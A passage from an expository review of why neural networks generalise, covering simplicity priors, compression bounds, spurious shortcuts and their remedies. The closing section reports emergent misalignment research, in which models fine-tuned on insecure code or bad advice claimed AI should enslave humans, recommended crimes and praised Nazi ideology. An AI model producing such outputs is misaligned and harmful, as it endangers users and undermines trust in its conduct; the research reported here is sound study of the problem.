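The points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) lie on a straight line. The polynomials of degree three or less that pass through all three have the form $wx + (1-w)x^3$. If the learner considers only these perfect fits, the penalty is $\gamma w^2 + \gamma^3(1-w)^2$, which is smallest when $w = \gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$.

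| γ | Chosen curve | Prediction at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all powers penalised equally) | 0.50x + 0.50x³ | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.80x + 0.20x³ | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.99x + 0.01x³ | 2.06 |

The straight line predicts 2. Wilson writes that the model will choose this line, but that is only approximately true for a penalty on squares, which leaves some of the cubic term, though less as the penalty gets steeper. If a fourth point is added at (2, 8), all three learners switch to $x^3$, the only cubic that fits all four points. A learner restricted to straight lines cannot fit them.

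Wilson tested the idea on three problems with varying numbers of examples. He compared a quadratic with two polynomials of order 15, one penalised and one not. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others at every sample size. A penalised polynomial of order 150 described structured data reasonably well and could also fit pure noise. This reproduces, without a neural network, the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues found.

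Most neural networks have no explicit penalty for complexity. Wilson argues that size itself acts as one, because larger networks often compress into smaller files after training than smaller networks do. He calls the reason for this an open question.

### Bounds for networks that compress

Compression matters because the weighted bound for short rules has a version that allows for training errors. If a trained network takes K bits to write down, then with probability at least 1 − d

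$$\text{true risk} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/d)}{2m}}.$$

To use the bound, a researcher fixes a coding scheme in advance, trains a network by any method, measures its training error, compresses the network and counts the bits. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who used a bound from this family to show, with at least 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. A network that fits all 50,000 training pictures would have to compress to about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, to reach that figure with the simple formula above.

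The bound is useless for a network that has memorised random labels. Writing down 50,000 labels chosen at random from ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them all can almost never be compressed below that size. The bound on its error rate is then at least 1.07, and no error rate can exceed 1. Unlike a bound based on capacity, a bound based on compressed size therefore separates networks that learned something from those that only memorised.

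PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester developed in the 1990s, reduce the number of bits further by covering a whole group of rules at once. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to 1,024 rules, and 256 of them do about equally well on the examples. Naming a single rule out of the 1,024 takes 10 bits. If the learner instead picks one of the 256 at random for each prediction, she needs only 2 bits, because she has only narrowed the 1,024 rules to a quarter of them. In general, the number of bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which measures how far the learner's final distribution Q has moved from the prior P.

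### The preference in random weights

Wilson built a preference for simple curves into his polynomial. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the preference a network has before any training. Their problems resemble the library's but have seven yes/no features, which makes 128 possible cases and $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) possible rules. They set a network's weights at random, recorded the resulting rule and repeated this 100 million times. The prior probability P(f) of a rule f is the chance that random weights produce it.

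They compared this prior with each rule's Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No procedure can calculate K in general, so they estimated it by compressing the rule's 128 answers with a method like those used for zip files. In ordinary networks, the prior was roughly proportional to $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit of complexity roughly halved it.

That rate matters because the number of rules with complexity K grows roughly as $2^K$. The two effects cancel, so the 20-bit rules have about the same total weight as the 100-bit rules. A slightly weaker preference would leave most of the weight on complex rules. If the prior fell as $2^{-0.8K}$, any one 20-bit rule would still be $2^{64}$ times as probable as any one 100-bit rule, but there are so many more 100-bit rules that together they would have 65,536 times the total weight of the 20-bit rules.

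Earlier studies had found a similar bias but could not vary it much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues varied the bias by changing the spread of the random starting weights in networks built with the tanh function. A wider spread moves these networks from an ordered regime, where similar inputs produce similar outputs, to a chaotic one, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The team compared a spread of 1 with a spread of 8. Even with a spread of 8, the simplest rules were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average rule, but there were so many complex rules that random weights mostly produced complex ones.

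They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 cases until the fit was perfect, and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ rules fit any such sample, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. When the true rule was simple, the network with a spread of 1 made far fewer mistakes than the one with a spread of 8. It usually learned a rule simpler than the true one, while the other network usually learned a more complex one. When the true rule was very complex, both did badly.

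Another experiment used 100 training cases and discarded any solution above a chosen complexity limit. Once the limit was high enough to allow the true rule, raising it further increased the random learner's error linearly, as the classical bound for finite classes suggests. The network with the stronger preference for simple rules rarely used the extra rules, so its error hardly changed.

This is good evidence that the preference for simple rules causes the networks to predict well on these problems. The spread of the starting weights could also affect training, which would weaken this conclusion. But Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks' rules fairly accurately from the prior and the data, without modelling the training method. This suggests that most of the preference is already in the random weights.

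The evidence from images is less direct. Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures also made worse predictions as the spread grew. These problems were too large for a full calculation, so the researchers used a different measure of complexity, an estimate of how densely the boundaries between categories lie.

A network's preference for simple rules helps only when the true rule is simple, and the no-free-lunch theorems apply to networks as to any other learner. Ard Louis, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Oxford's *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor* that the success of networks on scientific problems reflects something deep about the structure of the natural world.

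### Is this Occam's razor or an assumption?

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training favours some of the rules that fit the data, and that people may reasonably find those rules simple, but they argue that calling this preference "Occam's razor" makes it look better supported than it is. The classical theorems link the low capacity of a model class to a small generalisation gap. The newer explanations appeal instead to the simplicity of a single rule, such as its smoothness, small norm or short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking any of these properties to good predictions, and each property depends on the language or parameters used to describe the rule. They conclude that "simplicity" here stands for a substantive assumption about which rules are good.

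Every learner needs some assumption, but they argue that the classical guarantee holds even for a badly chosen class, where a high training error will probably reveal the bad choice. Training error gives no such warning for a network that can fit anything, and the network's success depends entirely on having the right preference.

In *Solomonoff induction* (2026), Sterkenburg points out that Mingard's study faces the same difficulty as Solomonoff's method, since any predictor that people can run relies on some computable description length. Mingard and colleagues report that other complexity measures gave similar results. That makes their finding more robust but does not show that real-world problems will be simple by those measures.

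Compression bounds apply to a single trained network, so they seem to be a counterexample, but Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bounds depend on a prior and are tight only when the rules that fit the data are compressible under it. Lotfi and colleagues justified this compressibility by pointing to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real data sets, which is again an assumption about the problems. Sterkenburg and colleagues also ask whether Wilson's bound is just structural risk minimisation with description length as the penalty.

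Wilson's paper predates this criticism but contains much of a reply to it. The bound is valid for any prior chosen in advance, even one that excludes the true rule, and an unsuitable prior only makes the bound loose. The size of the compressed file shows whether the guarantee is useful, so nobody has to assume that photographs are structured. Wilson regards structural risk minimisation as one way to express a soft preference, but says that people typically use it to limit capacity rather than to justify models of any size that fit their data perfectly.

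Wilson is right that the bound gives a real guarantee for an individual network. But like the earlier bounds for short rules, it holds for any code chosen in advance, so it doesn't show that simplicity makes a rule predict well. It also doesn't explain why networks trained on photographs can be compressed so much.

The bound is also weak when a network memorises noise. Suppose a tenth of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels are wrong, each replaced by another category at random. Recording these errors takes about 39,000 bits, so the bound on the error of a network that fits every label is at least 52 per cent. That is better than the 90 per cent error from guessing among ten categories, but it explains little about a network whose actual error is much lower.

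### Why might the preference suit real problems?

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify the assumption without endorsing any of them. The boldest is that the world is simple. Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher of physics, proposed in 2025 that scientists should treat simpler propositions as more likely to be laws of nature, and that this principle is too basic to justify further. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general claim hard to accept. They add that the success of machine learning might be evidence for it, but the task here is to explain that success.

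Another possible explanation is that people make the data simple by choosing the categories, standardising the measurements and assembling examples into uniform collections. They need not put in any particular pattern by hand, since an image-recognition network still starts from raw pixels. This explanation seems weaker for text from the internet, where people do little more than gather what others have written.

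The preference for simple rules might instead suit only some subjects. Damien Teney and colleagues reported in 2025 that the simplicity bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but not for learning from tables. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs have distinctive statistical regularities and that deep networks are good at finding them. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this approach a retreat because it replaces a general principle with a separate investigation for each subject.

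Wilson defends a broader version, citing work in which Goldblum and colleagues used compression to derive generalisation bounds for networks designed for images but applied to tables of data. He concludes that natural data and neural networks share a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity. A local assumption still seems the most credible of the three, though this result suggests that it may hold for a wide range of data.

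### Does the preference work with few examples?

How much of this applies to small samples depends partly on where the preference comes from. Wilson and others support the volume hypothesis, which holds that, among all weight settings that fit the training data, those that predict well take up far more space than those that predict badly. If so, almost any method of finding a fit would find one that predicts well. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains why the volumes can differ so much. A region twice as wide in each of N directions has $2^N$ times the volume, which for 100 weights is a factor of about $10^{30}$.

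The most direct test, "guess and check", draws random weights until a network fits all the examples, then compares that network with one trained by gradient descent. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes early tests in which both methods generalised similarly, though only on very simple tasks. Guessing soon becomes impractical as the number of examples grows. Peleg and Hein note in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) that a random function fits n yes/no labels with probability $1/2^n$, which is about one in four billion for 32 examples.

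*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) compares networks trained by gradient descent with randomly sampled ones across sample sizes, using three architectures and two data sets. The trained networks had their largest advantage when there were few examples, and the advantage generally shrank as the data grew. So with a small sample, the training method matters more and the preference in the random weights is less reliable by itself. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, the volume hypothesis fails when the network is wide compared with its depth.

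The guarantees are weak for small samples. With 20 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the compression bound on the error is 0.27 even for a rule that takes no bits to describe, and 1.3 for a rule of 100 bits. Mingard and colleagues use a related estimate that puts the error at no more than roughly $\ln(1/P(S))/m$, where P(S) is the probability that random weights fit the whole sample. If random weights fitted the assistant's six books one time in five, the estimate would be 0.27. If they fitted one time in 64, as a random rule would, it would be 0.69, which is worse than a coin toss. A proper guarantee would add at least 0.5 to allow for an unrepresentative sample.

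The preference still operates with few examples. Belkin's smoother curve went through only ten points, and Wilson's penalised polynomial did well on his smallest samples. Wilson also notes that Gaussian processes, very flexible models with a strong soft preference for simple functions, often compare best with other methods on small data sets. Mingard also used only 64 training cases, but these were half of all possible cases. A learner with six examples out of millions of possible cases depends much more on having a suitable preference.

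These experiments also used networks that started from random weights. A large language model has already trained on a vast amount of text before it sees a few examples. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in such models comes from biases that training adds to the initial preference for simplicity.

### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation, which no experiment can resolve. But experiments could show whether simplicity is why large networks predict well. Researchers would need to choose a measure of simplicity in advance, train many networks that all fit the same data perfectly, and check whether the measure identifies the ones that predict best. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) offers a candidate measure, the effective degree of a polynomial that approximates the trained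 network. Across architectures and data sets, this degree tracked generalisation better than sharpness, a widely used measure of how quickly error rises when the weights change.

Researchers could test whether simplicity causes better predictions by repeating Mingard's experiment on large modern networks, changing the preference for simplicity while keeping the final training error and as much else as possible the same. A correlation would not be enough, because something else might make networks both simpler and more accurate. If simplicity is the cause, weakening the preference should make predictions worse on problems with simple rules and make little difference on problems with very complex ones. To find out whether this holds for small samples, researchers would have to run the test with perhaps 5 to 50 examples, on problems that nobody had selected for having simple answers.

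Even a clear result would not answer the objection of Sterkenburg and colleagues unless someone could also say when a preference for simple rules is appropriate. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out an answer for every possible problem, so a useful theorem would have to state a condition on the data. Researchers would then need to measure that condition in a new subject area before training a network, and use it to predict whether the preference will help there.

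## When the simplest pattern in a small sample is spurious

A preference for simple rules misleads a learner when the simplest rule that fits the sample is not the one she is meant to learn. The simple rule may fit the sample by luck, or it may be a real regularity that holds only where the examples came from. More examples soon rule out a lucky fit, but if they come from the same source, they may never show that the regularity fails elsewhere.

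### Matches by luck

Suppose a learner wants to predict a yes/no answer from one of 1,000 yes/no features, each of which is a coin toss unrelated to the answer. A given feature matches the answers in all m examples with probability $2^{-m}$, so the expected number of features that do so is $1{,}000/2^m$. That is about 31 after 5 examples, about 1 after 10, and about 0.001 after 20.

The numbers rise if she tries more kinds of rules. With the same 1,000 features, she could also try 499,500 rules of the form "the answer is yes when these two features differ".

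| What she searches | Lucky matches, 5 examples | 10 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 single features | 31 | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| 499,500 pairs that differ | 15,609 | 488 | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000 single features | 31,250 | 977 | 0.95 |

Suppose the true rule is one more feature, added to the original 1,000. If the learner picks at random among the features that fit, she finds the true one 3 per cent of the time after 5 examples, 64 per cent after 10 and over 99.9 per cent after 20.

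Each extra feature could match by coincidence, so a wider search needs more examples. To keep the expected number of chance matches below 0.05, she needs 15 examples for 1,000 features and 25 for a million. The increase is only ten because each additional example halves the expected number of chance matches.

This favourable rate requires a learner that relies on very few features. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Multitask Feature Selection* (2009) cites a 2004 result on linear models that spread weight over many features. With a penalty on the sizes of the weights (L1), which pushes most of them to zero, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. With a penalty on their squares (L2), it grows in proportion to the number itself, though *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) specifies that this is the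 worst case. The squared penalty does not change when the features are replaced with rotated mixtures of them, so it does not favour a rule that uses one original feature.

Medical researchers ran into this problem when they began measuring the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Simon (2003), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, describes a simulation with 20 invented patients, each with 6,000 random measurements. The researchers arbitrarily split the patients into two classes of ten and built a rule to tell the classes apart. In 98.2 per cent of the simulated data sets, the rule made no mistakes on the patients used to build it.

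Cross-validation helped only when it also covered the choice of genes. Some researchers choose the most promising genes using all the patients before holding any back to test the rule. With that method, the simulation still gave zero errors 90.2 per cent of the time. Holding each patient back before choosing the genes gave a median of 11 errors out of 20, about the same as guessing. Simon found the same mistake in published work, including a breast cancer study. For patients who stayed free of disease, the estimated error rate in that study was 27 per cent with the faulty method and 41 per cent with the correct one.

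### Patterns that hold in the sample and fail elsewhere

Proper cross-validation does not detect a shortcut, such as the red labels at the library desk, because the held-back examples contain it too. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists shortcuts that researchers have found, including image textures, backgrounds, rare words and clinical rules of thumb. A model that relies on a shortcut can have high average accuracy and still do very badly on some groups of cases.

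Simplicity can make such patterns attractive even when a better predictor is available. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed this with invented data. Each example was a list of 50 numbers and belonged to one of two classes. A cut-off at zero on the first number separated the classes, except in a tenth of the examples, where that number fell in a narrow band around zero and gave no information. A rule based on the first number could therefore be right 95 per cent of the time. Each of the other 49 numbers predicted the class perfectly, but a rule based on one of them needed six cut-offs, because the classes alternated across seven bands of values.

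Networks trained on the 49 banded numbers alone reached 100 per cent accuracy on new examples. Networks also given the first number reached only 94 to 95 per cent. Shuffling the banded numbers among the test examples left this accuracy almost unchanged, while shuffling the first number reduced it to 50 per cent. These networks had therefore learned nothing useful from the banded numbers, even though these were the better predictors. They still got 98 to nearly 100 per cent of the training examples right, so they must have memorised most of the examples they could not classify from the first number.

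LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that something similar happens in a small network trained by gradient descent. The true answer is yes when two features differ, and a third feature, the shortcut, usually matches the answer. The part of the network that responds to the shortcut grows exponentially from early in training. The network soon gets most examples right by a wide margin, which leaves little error to drive further learning, so the true rule stays suppressed. On examples where the shortcut doesn't match the answer, accuracy falls towards zero, even when the network has enough data to learn the true rule had there been no shortcut.

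The theorem requires the share of such exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of features grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that, when the share is fixed, the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut.

### A compression account of which pattern wins

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses minimum description length to predict when a network will switch from one pattern to another. If a rule takes L bits to state and each answer then takes c more bits on average, the total for N examples is $L + cN$, and the learner picks the rule with the lowest total. A rule that is always right has c = 0, and a rule with more errors has a higher c. Because cN grows with the number of examples, the learner shifts from rules with a small L towards rules with a small c as N increases.

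Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to state and is wrong on 10 per cent of examples. Encoding each answer with the shortcut takes an average of $-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 = 0.469$ bits. The true rule takes 60 bits to state and is never wrong. For $N$ examples, the totals are equal when $10 + 0.469N = 60$, so the shortcut gives a shorter total than the true rule until there are about 107 examples. The learner could also memorise the answers, using one bit for each.

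| Examples | Memorise the answers | Shortcut | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14.7 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 33.5 | 60 |
| 107 | 107 | 60.2 | 60 |
| 200 | 200 | 103.8 | 60 |

Memorising is the simplest option up to 18 examples, the shortcut from 19 to 106, and the true rule after that. The last switch depends heavily on how often the shortcut fails. If the shortcut is wrong on 25 per cent of examples, the true rule becomes the simplest option at 62 examples. If it is wrong on 1 per cent, the switch happens at about 620, and if it is never wrong in the sample, the switch never happens.

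To test the account, Marty and colleagues modified Colored MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which colour serves as a shortcut. The task was to classify each digit as below 5 or at least 5. In one version, a digit's shape always indicated the right answer, and its colour did so in 75 per cent of the pictures. The researchers trained small networks on samples of different sizes and tested them on pictures in which only one feature predicted the answer. With few examples the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. More data helped here, as in the worked case.

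In another version of the experiment, more data made the results worse. The researchers mislabelled 15 per cent of the pictures, so shape could predict at most 85 per cent of the labels. The pictures came from two equally common settings. Red meant "at least 5" in one and green did in the other, so colour alone predicted nothing. But a column of pixels at the edge of each picture held one of 100 random patterns, 50 from each setting. A network that memorised which patterns belonged to which setting could use pattern and colour together to predict every label, including the wrong ones.

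Memorising 100 patterns takes many bits, so the networks relied on shape when they had a moderate number of examples. With many more, they switched to the patterns, which would be useless in a new setting. Suppose the shape rule takes 60 bits to describe and is wrong 15 per cent of the time, while the pattern rule takes 1,000 bits and is never wrong. Correcting the shape rule's errors takes another 0.61 bits per example, so the switch comes at about 1,540 examples. Marty and colleagues conclude that there can be a range of sample sizes in which the network learns the intended rule, because the sample is large enough to rule out a simple shortcut but too small to make a complicated one worthwhile.

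The account also correctly predicted that networks would abandon colour sooner when the researchers made it less reliable, and that they would take longer to adopt the patterns when there were more of them to memorise. Across all the versions, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

The researchers measured how simple a rule is by how quickly a network learns it. They trained networks on growing samples in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra prediction error before learning was complete. The account is therefore partly circular as an explanation of why networks prefer simple features, because "simple" here means "easy for this kind of network to learn". It is still useful for prediction, because the researchers measured each feature separately and correctly forecast which one the networks would favour when the features competed.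 However, they tested only small networks on small pictures, and the theory assumes that a learner uses one feature at a time, whereas the real networks switched between features gradually.

### Networks with a weaker preference for simplicity

If the preference for simple rules causes these failures, weakening it might help. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) weakened it in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by changing the activation function, the formula each unit in a network applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, which encourages smooth, simple rules.

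The researchers defined the activation function by about 50 adjustable points, so it could take almost any shape. They trained a network from fresh random weights with the function fixed, measured its error on held-back examples, and adjusted the points to reduce that error. They then repeated this with new weights and different examples so that the function would suit the task rather than one particular network.

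For sorting images into categories, the learned functions were barely better than ReLU, and some came out looking very like GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU that is already in wide use. The benefits were much clearer on several other tasks:

- When a network had to output the digit in a picture as a number instead of choosing a category, learned functions improved its accuracy and produced more complex rules.
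- On 16 tables of real data, ordinary networks did worse than decision trees on average, and learned functions closed the gap. A version with a separate function for each column sometimes beat the trees.
- On 22 algorithmic tasks, such as addition that wraps round at 27, a single function learned from all of them scored 61.5 per cent on average, compared with 19.9 per cent for ReLU.

These results are good evidence that the standard preference for simplicity is too strong for some problems. They don't show that a preference for complexity would be a better default, since simple rules were the most accurate on some of the tables. Each function also had to be learned from held-back examples or related tasks, which someone with only a few examples may not have.

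Teney and colleagues also tested the method on shortcuts. They put a handwritten digit next to a photograph in each training image, and either one was enough to predict the category. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. With a function chosen to favour photographs, the network used them much more. But the researchers found that function by scoring candidates on images where only the photograph was informative, so they had to decide beforehand which pattern the network should learn. With long enough training, the network still came to rely mostly on the digits.

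### Why the sample cannot say which pattern is meant

Nothing in those training images showed that the photograph was the right feature to learn and the digit was a shortcut. *FiLoRA* (2026) found that some of the features most strongly associated with the labels in real data sets were mainly spurious, so the strength of a correlation does not show whether a feature is spurious either. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that a learner that sees only inputs and labels cannot in general tell which features are spurious.

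Their example has two yes/no features and data pooled from two equally common settings. Suppose the first feature matters, and it agrees with the label 75 per cent of the time in both settings. The second agrees 80 per cent of the time in one setting and 90 per cent in the other, or 85 per cent overall. Now suppose the second feature matters instead, and it agrees with the label 85 per cent of the time in both settings. The first agrees 80 per cent of the time in one setting and 70 per cent in the other, or 75 per cent overall. In both cases the features err independently of each other, so every combination of features and label has the same frequency in the pooled data, and a learner can't distinguish the two cases however much of that data it has.

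If the learner knows which setting each example came from, she can see which feature stays equally reliable across settings. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses this information to look for features that support the same best prediction in every setting. Lin and colleagues tested it on two versions of the coloured digits, one with shape as the intended feature and the other with colour. The spurious feature agreed with the label in only 10 per cent of the test pictures. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

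| Method | Does it know the settings? | Shape intended | Colour intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from failures | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Training on the intended feature only | not needed | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL infers the settings from an ordinary network's mistakes. It did as well as IRM when shape was the intended feature, because the ordinary network had relied on colour and its mistakes revealed that shortcut. The same procedure led to the wrong feature when colour was intended. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), which introduced EIIL, acknowledges that the ideal version requires knowing the spurious feature or having a model that relies on it.

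### Remedies and the information they use

Data from varied settings can help a learner rule out a shortcut if the learner knows which setting each example came from or has a clue such as its date or location. The shortcut must also be more reliable in some settings than in others, or the learner can't distinguish it from the intended rule. If every branch of a library puts red labels on its old books, for example, comparing branches won't show that label colour is a shortcut. Lin and colleagues also cite reports that IRM works less well with large networks, which tend to overfit.

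A more direct remedy is to find examples on which the candidate rules disagree. An assistant choosing between age and red labels needs only one old book without a red label. A random sample may not include such a book. If the shortcut fails in 2.5 per cent of cases, 60 per cent of random samples of 20 contain no exceptions. Someone who suspects a particular shortcut can look for exceptions, but *ShortcutProbe* (2025) points out that identifying shortcuts accurately takes knowledge of the subject.

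Even when the sample contains exceptions, a flexible network can memorise them and keep using the shortcut, much as Shah's networks did. Many methods therefore give the exceptions more weight during training. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods, all but one of which require each example to be labelled for whether the suspected shortcut is present.

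Other methods try to use less information. Just Train Twice trains one network, assumes its mistakes are mostly exceptions to the shortcut, and gives those examples extra weight in a second round of training. It still needs a small set of examples with shortcut labels to choose its settings. Deep Feature Reweighting assumes the network has learned both the shortcut and the true rule, so it retrains only the last layer to change the balance between them. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof supports the assumption behind Just Train Twice, that networks learn the shortcut first. The proof also suggests that Deep Feature Reweighting could fail when exceptions are extremely rare, because the network may have learned very little of the true rule.

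Raising the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, can produce a similar reweighting without any labels. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that higher rates reduced reliance on shortcuts across several kinds of network and data set, including a large pretrained network that classified photographs of faces.

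The proposed explanation is that large steps quickly make a network very confident. Consider a batch of 40 examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer for one. If the network assigns the shortcut's answer a probability of 60 per cent every time, the exception accounts for about 4 per cent of the total training loss. If it assigns 99.9 per cent, the exception accounts for over 99 per cent, because the usual loss function is very high for confident mistakes. Training then mostly serves to correct the exception. In the experiments, the networks in which exceptions came to make up the largest share of the loss also did best on test data where the shortcut no longer helped.

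This is fairly strong evidence for the effect, but the effect depends on having exceptions in the training data. They made up 2.5 or 10 per cent of the examples in the main image experiments. A sample of 20 might include none, and then no learning rate can help. Shah and colleagues had also varied the learning rate and three other settings, and their networks still relied on the simple number. One possible reason is that the uninformative examples lay close to the cut-off, where a network is unlikely to be confident, so there were few confident mistakes to correct. The benefit also depends on the intended pattern being the one that explains the exceptions. If the exceptions are labelling errors, giving them extra weight makes matters worse.

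The remaining option is to change the prior. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data can make complicated but reliable features easier to learn. If earlier experience shortened the description of the true rule in the worked case from 60 bits to 15, the learner would choose it after 16 examples instead of 107. Without such a reduction, the learner could not reach the true rule from fewer than 60 examples, however well chosen, because memorising the answers would take fewer bits. But pretraining can just as easily make the shortcut easier to learn, if the shortcut was common in the earlier data.

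Each of these remedies adds information that the original examples lack: which setting they came from, which cases are exceptions, or which kinds of rule to expect. Without such information, a method that chooses the intended rule in one problem must choose the wrong one in another problem that has identical data but a different intended rule.

### How to tell whether a remedy generalises

A shortcut can raise accuracy on new examples from the same source, so higher accuracy there is not evidence that a remedy has worked. Researchers have to include test cases where the shortcut is absent or misleading, and score each group separately. They also need to know whether the model was using the shortcut before the remedy. *UNMASK* (2026) distinguishes the spurious correlations in a data set from those a trained model relies on, which may be fewer. Researchers can check whether a model relies on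 a feature by changing only that feature and seeing whether the answers change, as Shah and Marty did by shuffling one feature at a time.

Lin's pair of tasks is useful because it shows whether a method uses information about the intended rule or just has a fixed bias that suits one benchmark. EIIL would have looked successful if the researchers had tested it only on shape. A good remedy should pass both tasks when it has the relevant information.

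Researchers should also test a remedy on shortcuts its designers did not know about when they chose its settings, and on data with several shortcuts at once. The reproducibility study covered only one shortcut at a time, but real data can contain many, and removing one could lead a model to rely on another.

The biggest gap in the evidence is on small samples. Shah's image experiments used 50,000 training pictures, and most tests of remedies use data sets far larger than a handful of examples. To find out what works with 5 to 50 examples, researchers would need to repeat each test on many random samples of that size and report how often the learner chose the intended rule. They would also need to report how many samples contained an exception to the shortcut. Otherwise a remedy could look effective because the samples happened to include an example that ruled out the shortcut.

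## How far a rule learned from narrow examples spreads

A learner can pick the right feature and still not know where the rule stops. Suppose every book the assistant sees comes from the ground floor, and the old ones always stay. "Old books stay" and "old books on the ground floor stay" both fit, but they give different results for every old book upstairs. If each condition takes 5 bits, the wider rule takes 5 bits and the narrower one takes 10, so a prior of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the rule's length in bits, favours the wider rule by 32 to 1. "Always do X" is generally shorter than "do X only here", so a learner that prefers short rules will tend to apply them outside the area where it learned them.

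Seeing a thousand more ground-floor books would leave the odds at 32 to 1, because both rules give the same answers for them. The size principle could reverse those odds if the examples were random draws from the books that must stay. If half of the old books are upstairs, six ground-floor books in a row favour the narrower rule by 64 to 1. But the principle does not apply if the librarian decided to train the assistant downstairs.

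Developers put language models in much the same position when they fine-tune them, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to one task. Unlike examples in a prompt, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The developer chooses the questions, and training usually scores only the model's answers, so the training objective does not treat the narrow range of questions as evidence for a narrow rule. These data sets often contain thousands of examples, but all of them may come from a single subject.

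### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the best-known case of such spread in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Every answer was code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention.

The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new requests, as it had been trained to. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, claiming that AI should enslave humans, recommending crimes and praising Nazi ideology. On eight selected questions, another language model graded 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned, meaning clearly harmful. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. After the same fine-tuning, the rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero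 for weaker models. Betley and colleagues named the effect "emergent misalignment".

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the choice of questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the original study found a rate of only 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The rule "write insecure code" fits the data equally well with or without the request, so that rule alone can't explain the harmful answers. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the apparent intent of an assistant that gives insecure code to someone who did not ask for it.

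Other teams have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and several other kinds of data, in models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised a 70-billion-weight Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Language models wrote most of these data sets, but Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found the effect with chemistry answers people posted online (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026).

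The effect varies widely, however. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on questions from outside the training subject. They expressed each increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible, so a rise from 10 to 55 per cent counts as 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on ordinary tests, and the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen's unusual architecture. After training on the insecure code, these models gave essentially no misaligned answers to the original eight questions. Each result comes from a single training run, but together they show that the choice of model and data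 can matter as much as how narrow the examples are.

### The narrow solution and the general one

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why a model trained on bad medical advice learns more than how to give bad medical advice. They forced a model to learn only that narrow rule and compared the result with what it learns by default.

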